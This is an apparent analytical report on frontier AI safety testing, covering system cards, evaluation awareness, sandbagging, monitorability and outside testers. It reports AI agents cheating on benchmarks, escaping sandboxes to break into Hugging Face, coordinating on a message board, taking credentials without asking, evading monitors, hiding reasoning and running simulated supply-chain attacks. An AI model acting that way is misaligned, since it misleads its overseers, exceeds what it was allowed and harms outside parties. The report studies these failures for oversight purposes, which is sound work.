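| Complying with the gore policy (higher is better) | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Avoiding data overwrites (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Long self-harm conversations (higher is better) | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.905 |
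| Unintended outcomes in office work (lower is better) | 18.8% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| The same, with a confirmation policy (lower is better) | 8.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |

In the overwriting test, the model works on a task while the tester inserts changes and data that the model must not destroy. Luna's score implies a failure rate of about 27%, compared with 17% for Sol. OpenAI notes that its larger models are generally better at completing complex tasks without such conflicts. This is a problem for the ceiling argument, which assumes that more capability never raises safety. The assumption is reasonable for weapons, because an error-prone assistant is less useful to an attacker, but in ordinary work the errors themselves can cause harm.

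The gore result is weaker evidence. If the test has 65 prompts, as the scores suggest, Luna failed eight more than Sol, and chance could explain that.

On other tests, Sol did worse than a cheaper model in its family. It had the lowest score of the three on long self-harm conversations, and Terra did best in the office tests. Which model had the most unintended outcomes depended on the confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask for the user's approval. Luna had the most without the policy, and Sol had the most with it. Sol's results would therefore have been a valid upper limit for Luna's with the policy but not without it, although the two models were only about a point apart both times.

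A model may also behave better because it is less capable. In an updated version of the planted-target test, OpenAI found that Sol tried to attack the off-limits system in 59.6% of runs and Luna in 19.7%. About nine in ten of Sol's attempts succeeded, compared with half of Luna's. Luna may have tried less often partly because it saw fewer ways to break in. If so, a more capable successor could try more often, though GPT-6 Luna didn't attack the target at all.

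The GPT-6 family has a clearer example of a weaker model behaving worse. In the test with improper instructions on a message board, GPT-6 Astra never followed them, but GPT-6 Sol did in 11% of the runs in which it found the board. The smaller GPT-6 Luna never followed them either, although it found the board less often than the others. Astra's result would have been a poor predictor of Sol's, even though OpenAI used the same types of data and training for both.

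Resistance to jailbreaks also varies within the family. These are the shares of attacks that each model withstood in OpenAI's fixed tests:

| Attacks | Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The biology attacks succeeded nearly ten times as often against Luna as against Astra. Luna withstood more cybersecurity attacks than Sol, though over-refusal may explain part of that difference.

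A developer has more reason to apply one product's test results to another when both run the same model. Anthropic tested the alignment of Claude Mythos 5 and expected Claude Fable 5's to be similar, because the two differ only in their safeguards. That reasoning doesn't extend to a separately trained model with a similar name.

### A lower class can contain a stronger model

Anthropic places its Opus class below its Mythos class, but Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, 2026, matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in the Opus 5.5 system card. For much of that year, test results had fit the class order. In June, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development, according to Anthropic. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests Anthropic reported.

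Price didn't indicate the change either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5, yet handles most tasks as well as Fable 5.1 does.

The models' ranking also depended on the domain. Opus 5.5 was at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in AI research, but its helpful-only version was slightly less capable at running a simulated influence campaign. Mythos 5.1's results could therefore be used as an upper bound on Opus 5.5's abilities in influence campaigns, but not in hacking. Anthropic based the safeguards on the measured abilities, giving Opus 5.5 cybersecurity protections about as robust as those on Fable 5.1, with a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks.

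A week later, the Sonnet class, which ranks below Opus, also improved. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits*, reported that Sonnet 5.5 beat Anthropic's flagship on an agentic programming test. It was also the first Sonnet to ship with the kind of cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic had reserved for its best models. One programming test doesn't show that Sonnet 5.5 is better at hacking than the flagship, but it is a good reason to measure its hacking ability directly.

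OpenAI's smaller models have also caught up with earlier flagships. GPT-5.6 was the first family in which OpenAI rated smaller models High in any category, only five months after it deployed its first model rated High in cybersecurity. By July 2026, it was wrong to assume that a developer's cheapest model is always below High.

A smaller model can also appear to lead because of how a test is scored. Terra scored 84.1% on OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge, the highest of the three GPT-5.6 models. But refusals count as correct answers in that score, so Terra may have come first by refusing more often.

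### More computing time, same report

Developers sometimes make the opposite inference and use a standard model's results as evidence that a more powerful version is safe. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models at a much higher price. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, but it uses more computing power to work on a problem along several lines in parallel. Customers pay for Pro to get better performance, so the standard model's results can't be an upper limit on what Pro can do.

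OpenAI's March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 covers GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.4 Pro, as Mahajan and a coauthor (2026) pointed out in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art). They had noticed a similar gap when they accidentally spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the standard version, and Pro did noticeably better. On questions about scientific figures, Pro without tools performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools.

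Mahajan and a coauthor found no published safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro. Their best guess is that it was the strongest model on biology tasks with both beneficial and dangerous uses from its release on December 11, 2025, until at least February 5, 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. This is a rough estimate, and OpenAI may have run tests that it didn't publish. They later added that Pro was probably the standard model with extra computing power, and that OpenAI had omitted Pro versions from its system cards since at least o3-pro.

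A commenter on the post suggested a rationale for this practice. Anyone can run the standard model many times and pick the best answer, so if that model is safe to release, a product that does the same thing should be safe too. This argument holds only if OpenAI tested the standard model with a comparable amount of computing power. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts. With eight independent attempts and a perfect way to pick out the right answer, it would succeed 83% of the time. Pro won't always pick the right answer, but the single-attempt score could still greatly understate what Pro can do.

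Some results carry over to Pro better than others. In its September biology results, OpenAI scored the tacit knowledge test using the most common of 32 answers, which already captures part of the benefit of parallel attempts. It scored single attempts on the other three tests for the High threshold.

In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) describes the standard model's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro, and says it tests Pro separately where the extra computing could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, considers this approach fine in most cases. OpenAI had earlier tested the Pro version of GPT-5 separately on biology because the standard model was close to the High threshold.

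This policy is reasonable when the standard model is far below a threshold, or when OpenAI already applies the safeguards that the next rating would require. It is risky when the standard model is just below a threshold, and OpenAI has to recognize those cases in advance. Even Mahajan and a coauthor thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI had placed classifiers between the model and its users.

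### How small steps add up

A chain of comparisons can mislead even if each comparison is sound. Suppose a developer fully assesses model A, including a trial with human participants, and A scores 50% on a cheap screening test. The developer then skips the trial for any new model that scores no more than 3 points above its predecessor, because a gap that small could be measurement error.

| Model | Screening score | Above its predecessor | Above model A |
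|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | – |
| B | 52% | 2 points | 2 points |
| C | 54% | 2 points | 4 points |
| D | 56% | 2 points | 6 points |
| E | 58% | 2 points | 8 points |
| F | 60% | 2 points | 10 points |

None of the models triggers a new trial, yet F is 10 points above the only model that went through one. With a margin of *m* points per release, scores can drift by up to *k* × *m* points over *k* releases. The problem gets worse as releases become more frequent, and OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 in seven months.

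For example, OpenAI's gore scores fell from 0.877 for GPT-5.2 to 0.831 for GPT-5.4, 0.800 for GPT-5.5 and 0.708 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If there were 65 prompts, the number of failures rose from 8 to 11, 13 and then 19. Chance could explain any single step, but it would produce a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 3% of the time. Starting from GPT-5.2 somewhat exaggerates the decline, because it had the best score in the table and the older GPT-5.1 scored 0.800. Readers can compare all these models because OpenAI retested the older ones and put the scores in one table. OpenAI also singled out gore as an exception to otherwise similar results.

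Gradual change is harder to judge when the developer hasn't said what result would be too high. In a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but he asked what number would have reached it. He doubted that the method would catch a decisive change in advance.

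Developers can avoid this problem by comparing each new model with the last one that was fully assessed. Under that rule, model C in the example would trigger a new trial because it is 4 points above A. If the developer found C's risk acceptable, C could become the new reference. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar safeguard in its rules for reference models.

Thresholds based on human performance also help. OpenAI compares its troubleshooting scores with those of human experts, so the threshold doesn't rise with each release. The system cards give no comparable threshold for gore or data overwrites, so drift in those areas is more likely to go unnoticed.

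Periodic full assessments, such as Anthropic's risk reports, are also useful because the original finding may be wrong. Anthropic rated Opus 5's alignment risk as very low in July 2026, partly because it had given Fable 5 the same rating. By September, Anthropic rated the risk from its newer models as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. If Fable 5's rating was too optimistic, Opus 5's probably was too. Comparing the two models again wouldn't have revealed this, because the error would affect both.

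A full assessment of one model can't guarantee that the next will resemble it. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Developers therefore still need to test each new model between full assessments.

### Missing tests and uneven safeguards

A family's card may say much less about some models than others. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI simulated deployment only with Sol, so readers have no forecast of how often Terra or Luna will break the rules in ordinary use, even though both did worse than Sol on hard gore prompts. OpenAI also concluded that none of the three models reached the Critical threshold in biology, but the only GPT-5.6 score in its table for the virus shell test is Sol's.

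OpenAI's tests of Sol and Terra show why it can be hard to predict how Luna, the third model in the family, will behave. The tests measured whether the models could control their written reasoning when told to, an ability that could help a model evade monitoring. When its reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Terra's ability stayed low, as in earlier models. Luna is probably no better at this than Sol, but these results don't show whether it is more like Sol or Terra.

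Safeguards can also differ with a model's price. When Astra uses tools for customers, a monitor checks for misaligned behavior. OpenAI says this monitoring takes significant computing power. The safeguards that GPT-6 Sol and Luna inherited from GPT-5.6 don't appear to include it, so GPT-6 Sol may be monitored less than Astra, even though it was the one that followed instructions on the message board. Astra's greater hacking ability is a good reason to monitor it first, but OpenAI's behavior tests suggest that GPT-6 Sol needs monitoring too.

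Cost may push developers toward this arrangement, because the same monitoring adds proportionally more to the cost of running a cheaper model. If monitoring costs one cent per task, it adds 10% to the cost of a ten-cent task but doubles the cost of a one-cent task.

GPT-5.6 Sol's stricter cybersecurity safeguards sometimes interfere with harmless work, so OpenAI lets ChatGPT and Codex users retry a prompt on a less capable model. This is a sensible way to reduce the disruption from false alarms, provided that the other model can't give dangerous help with the same request. OpenAI has to check this for each domain, because a model with a lower overall score could still give dangerous help in some of them.

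### When others can retrain the model

So far, the models in these comparisons have all run on their developers' servers. If a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitors. They can also train it further to remove its refusals or make it better at one dangerous task.

Releasing the new model's weights undermines most of the ceiling argument. The developer can no longer claim that the new model's safeguards are as strong as those of a reference model behind an API. It also can't rely on the smaller model's lower scores at release, because specialized training might close the gap. Smaller models are usually cheaper to retrain, so more people could do it.

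A larger model can still be a useful ceiling for a smaller one if the developer removes the larger model's refusals, trains it on the dangerous task and finds that it still falls well short of the threshold. The smaller model must also remain weaker after the same treatment. A finding that the larger model is safe because classifiers block its harmful answers doesn't show that the smaller model is safe.

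Mistakes are also harder to correct once a model's weights are released. If Anthropic finds that it has underestimated a model's risk, it can tighten the safeguards on its own servers or withdraw access, but it couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded. A developer that plans to release weights should therefore leave a wider safety margin before relying on another model's report.

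### The case for proportionate testing

Developers still have good reasons to treat some models more lightly than others. Doing so saves specialists' time and spares users of a weak model the strictest safeguards, which would block legitimate work for little benefit.

Anthropic chose safeguards for Claude Sonnet 5 in proportion to its cybersecurity ability. It found the model significantly less capable than Mythos 5 in this area, so it used safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Those models are more capable than Sonnet 5 but much less capable than Mythos 5, so they are a better guide to the protection Sonnet 5 needs. Anthropic also reported four cybersecurity tests of Sonnet 5 itself rather than inferring its ability from its name.

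The savings are easiest to defend for expensive tests of dangerous capabilities when cheaper tests in the same field show a large gap between the models. They are harder to defend for everyday behavior, because a cheap model may serve far more people than the flagship and so can cause more harm in total even with a lower failure rate. If it fails half as often but handles five times as many requests, it produces two and a half times as many failures.

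Many behavior tests are also automated, so a developer can run them on every model at modest cost. OpenAI already does this for much of its testing on harmful requests, prompt injection and health. Adding deployment simulation for the smaller models would be worthwhile.

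## Do test results predict how a model behaves after release?

Tests can predict common kinds of misbehavior after release fairly well. When OpenAI compared its forecasts for ChatGPT with real conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.5. But those forecasts covered known problems in ordinary chats. Prediction is harder for agents, for very rare events, and for models that act differently when they suspect a test.

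OpenAI forecasts the behavior of its coding agents by replaying past tasks with a new model. For GPT-6 Astra, it used tasks from its own staff, so it considers the results a better guide to risk inside the company than among customers. The replays also give some idea of what kind of trouble to expect. In one, the user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a service's secret key without asking and used it to read Slack messages. Astra received fewer flags overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but more for searching for credentials.

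### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, and its score would then overstate how well it behaves after release.

OpenAI searched for signs of this awareness in the reasoning that models wrote during the replayed coding tasks. It found them in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's on the same 54,218 tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

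Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol, possibly only because it more often suspected it was being tested. To check, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed this suspicion, which left at least 87% of the tasks. On those, Astra received about 57% fewer serious flags. The gap didn't shrink, so suspicion visible in the models' reasoning probably doesn't explain it.

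However, OpenAI could only exclude cases where a model wrote that it suspected a test. Astra tends to write less reasoning than Sol, and sometimes almost none, so it may suspect a test without writing it down. The comparison with the original traffic is also hard to interpret, because several different models produced that traffic and Astra may be more inclined than they were to mention tests. OpenAI also found that models reason about how they will be graded or monitored almost equally often in the simulation and in production, which is some evidence that the replayed tasks are realistic.

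Awareness of being tested is a bigger problem in artificial tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. However, across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

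A model can reason about a test without changing its behavior. OpenAI therefore separately measures oversight gaming, where a model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI uses an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to identify these cases from the reasoning. This method can flag cases where the reasoning seems to have led to the behavior, but it can't establish that the model would have acted differently without that reasoning.

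Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model may be careless if it thinks nothing around it is real. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considered this possibility after Astra attacked outside targets in simulated hacking challenges. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that the targets are simulated, the tests are much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then went beyond their assignment. A model that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a test could therefore still do real damage.

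The 43% that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5.2 isn't comparable with OpenAI's 9.6%, partly because Anthropic's readouts of internal activity can detect awareness that a model doesn't put in writing. Anthropic's audit scenarios are also mostly invented, while OpenAI replayed real tasks.

Neither figure measures how much the awareness changed the model's behavior. Evaluators could test this by suppressing the internal activity associated with awareness, rerunning the same scenarios and checking whether the model misbehaves more often. If the rate of misbehavior barely increased, the original scores would be much more credible, even if the model had often suspected a test.

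### Sandbagging

A model that recognizes a capability test could also fail it on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In its first trends report, from December 2025, AISI found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when asked to, but it had no evidence of models trying this spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

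Models' ability to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, has become more worrying because Astra can usually get past a monitor when OpenAI tells it to underperform and avoid detection. This weakens the evidence that models don't sandbag unprompted, since much of that evidence is that monitors found no sandbagging.

Deliberately failing a test, known as sandbagging, may also be unusually easy to hide. OpenAI thinks Astra can't conceal reasoning that it needs to complete a task. But a model needs very little reasoning to give a wrong answer, so this limit is less reassuring for sandbagging than for complicated sabotage.

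There is a little evidence about what Astra does unprompted. AISI found no cases of it sabotaging AI safety research in tests that didn't ask it to, but OpenAI saw some cases in which Astra tried to evade a monitor just because it knew the monitor was there, which Sol didn't do. Evading a monitor in this way is closer to a spontaneous tendency than anything a model does on instruction, though it isn't sandbagging.

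Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, matters most when a low score is the developer's main reason for leaving out a safeguard. If the safeguards are already in place, a model can't avoid them by scoring just below the threshold.

### Scores that are too low or too high

Even without deliberate underperformance, tests can understate what a model can do, so a capability score is only a lower bound. One reason is that users can make more attempts than the testers did. On SRE-Bench, OpenAI found that Astra's score rose from 88.0% in one attempt to 99.2% within four, and Sol's from 55.9% to 68.7%. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent) also consistently raised scores in AISI's hacking tests.

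The model may also improve after the test. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before release and later received a newer checkpoint, which did better and became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practicing attacks). Anyone who relied on the first result would have underestimated the model. Developers can reduce this risk by testing the model with more time and better tools than they expect users to have, and by retesting when the model or its tools change.

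A model scores too high when it has already encountered the test items, usually in its training data. To limit this contamination, OpenAI built its internal version of ExploitBench from software flaws of the previous three months.

Inflated scores on tests of dangerous capabilities at least err on the side of caution, but on tests of good behavior they make a model look safer than it is, because it may have learned the right response to a familiar scenario without learning the general rule. Astra's training data couldn't have included the alignment tests that OpenAI built after training it, but the next model's might include those tests or close copies.

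An agent with internet access can look for the answers during a test, even if it never saw them in training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computer systems while looking for test answers.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must write a working exploit for a software flaw. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The models ran as agents in sandboxes that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability.

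The trouble had started in May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. During training runs, agents faced tasks they couldn't complete without files from the internet. Some left notes in a shared internal system asking other agents for help, and the notes grew into a message board. Agents also found a way onto the internet.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access.
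- On June 27, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired it, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't realize that agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. By July 8, agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. They guessed that the hosting site Hugging Face might have the solutions to their tasks. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on July 20. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all work with the research model responsible for most of the damage.

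About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to an independent investigation published by the safety research group Redwood Research. Some agents refused to take part. One hesitated to run unauthorized code until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

#### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a very hard test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, but many kept hacking because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra hacking didn't raise their scores.

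OpenAI at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks (*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*). The timeline supports the later view, since the agents found another route within days of OpenAI closing one off in early July. Better containment is still necessary, but it has to block every route a persistent model might try.

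AISI has had similar trouble. It reports that a configuration mistake made one of its own hacking tests impossible, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. This set off a security alert. In August, AISI disclosed a more serious incident, in which agents took sustained action against real people during a test. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then restricted internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

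#### What it means for predictions

The incident is a poor guide to how Sol treats ordinary customers. OpenAI later found that its production setup and system prompt can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI produced both figures after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so they may overstate how well these safeguards would work against an unfamiliar problem.

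But the incident does show what a developer can miss by testing agents one at a time. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. A test of a single agent would have left out the messages, and a short test would have given the models' persistence little time to have an effect. The agents could also do far more together than any of them could alone because they shared discoveries, so even a test that draws out one agent's abilities well could understate what a group can do.

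OpenAI has since added tests based on what happened, including the planted-target test. It also checked the models' reasoning during that test for signs that they were considering contacting other agents. It found these signs in 43% of a sample of Sol's runs and in under 4% of Astra's. Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%.

These tests cover only part of the problem. None of them measures, for example, how often agents working for the same user in Codex contact one another, though OpenAI had noticed such contact in internal use. Tests based on the last incident may also miss new problems. OpenAI therefore now requires that the reasoning of any model at least as capable as Sol be monitored during all training and testing that involves tools.

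### Can monitoring make up for what tests miss?

If tests can't predict everything, developers have to catch some problems as they happen. But in December 2026, AISI reported that models are getting harder to monitor. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

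*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, gives AISI's main figures. Without writing down any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could manage only problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the increase is large, and a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't detect anything when the model writes none. OpenAI says it has no current plans to offer Astra in a mode without reasoning.

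AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The test measured what models can do when told to, and AISI gives no figure for how often they do it in ordinary use.

In a third experiment, AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by a code name, scored 32%, so the rate has not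 risen steadily.

AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself, so a developer can't assume a monitor that worked on one model will work on the next. A card that relies on monitoring to justify a release should include test results for that monitor on the new model, including cases where the model tries to avoid detection.

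## What do outside testers add?

AISI's results on monitoring come from people who didn't build the models and don't profit from their release. Developers bring in outside testers like AISI mainly for severe risks and for attacks on safeguards:

- **AISI**, the UK AI Security Institute, tests hacking ability, safeguards and whether agents exceed their instructions.
- **CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is its US counterpart in the Department of Commerce and concentrates on national security risks.
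- **METR**, a nonprofit, tests how much work a model can do without help, including AI research.
- **Apollo Research** looks for deception and for attempts to undermine oversight.
- **SecureBio** tests knowledge of dangerous biology and whether the safeguards block it.
- **Gray Swan** attacks models with jailbreaks and prompt injections.

The Frontier Model Forum considers outside tests especially helpful in specialized or classified fields, where a developer may lack the data or expertise. Apollo Research similarly argues that detecting deception isn't a core part of building a product, and that one outside group can spread its research across several developers. Both organizations accept that developers know their own models better than any outside tester could.

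### The terms of a test

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a tester needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, the tester can only send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access lets the tester examine all of the model's internal activity and train the model further.

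Outside testers' time with a model before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. In a few days, a tester can run its existing tests but can do little to design new ones or follow up on a strange result.

The snapshot matters too, since both AISI and SecureBio got different results from later versions of models they had already tested.

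Testers usually need a model's safeguards turned off to measure what it can do, and this can be dangerous. According to AISI's *Incident Report* on the test in which agents acted against real people, AISI gives agents access to the open internet and disables some safety filters.

Testers also benefit from seeing the model's reasoning, for the same reasons developers' own monitors do. Apollo Research (2026) argues that testers also need white-box access now that models can recognize when they are being evaluated.

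Developers have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester could use next-word probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and that supervising visitors takes staff time. They think developers could manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site document rooms. But METR, Apollo and CAISI still lack the time and access for rigorous testing, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS.

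### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26. OpenAI had given METR the final snapshot, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

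Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't get a reliable estimate. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR doesn't publish the rate, but says it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It adds that prompts and task wording can also affect how much a model cheats.

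The estimate depends enormously on how METR treats those attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails twice and cheats six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The task could therefore be beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it, or well within it, depending on how the tester counts cheating.

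The standard method understates Sol's ability if Sol could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives Sol credit for answers it didn't work out itself. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

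METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This conclusion was only partly independent, because METR based it on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

The cheating was probably the more valuable finding. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, "though absolute rates remain low". The GPT-5.6 card also mentions "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as R&D World reported. These statements are compatible with METR's, because METR's tasks may lead a model to cheat more often than ordinary work does. But a reader couldn't tell from either statement that the problem was big enough to ruin a measurement.

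METR found the obvious misbehavior somewhat reassuring because it reasoned that if OpenAI could detect this and was willing to share it, OpenAI would probably detect worse tendencies too. The Hugging Face break-in about two weeks later showed that METR had identified the right tendency, but METR's reasoning had not considered that OpenAI might see a warning and fail to act on it.

METR also warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. Astra misbehaved much less than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests, and its reasoning was harder to monitor. These results don't show that Astra has learned to evade detection, but METR says ruling that out would take deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide.

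### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Before Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would carry out supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on.

In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI asked Astra to complete a hacking test and checked whether it went outside the permitted targets. Other language models simulated the entire environment, so Astra's actions couldn't affect real systems. AISI turned off the cybersecurity classifiers to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened.

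In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks 29.2% of the time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*), more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. It created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

This is the opposite of what OpenAI found in its planted-target test, where Astra behaved far better than Sol. Astra may have learned to leave obvious traps alone but be better than Sol at finding routes nobody planted. It may also have attacked more freely because it suspected a simulation. Neither result shows how often Astra exceeds its limits for customers, who use it with its classifiers on, but together they are a good reason not to rely on a single test of this behavior.

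The Astra card includes some of AISI's results, such as the 60 attacks on outside targets in 499 runs (12%). The 29.2% figure presumably comes from different scenarios or instructions. AISI published its own report on September 28, 25 days after the release, and until then the public had only OpenAI's summary. Some cards include even less detail about outside testing. Anthropic cites METR's testing of Mythos 5 as consistent with its own conclusions about AI research, but doesn't indicate how strong METR's evidence was.

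Later outside results can also support a developer's decision. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) covers a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's design had passed a security review, and AISI hadn't planted any way in. Both Astra models solved it with their safeguards off. This makes OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra look better supported than it did after Irregular's tests, although the result concerns only one network.

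### Who controls access?

Developers generally choose their testers and can turn them away. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) reported that AISI might not get to test the companies' new models, and that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month. But AISI did later test a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2.

Developers also influence what testers publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible for a jailbreak that attackers could copy, but harder to defend for a finding that customers need before deciding whether to trust a model.

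METR signed a nondisclosure agreement for its evaluation of Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that the review didn't lead METR to change any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

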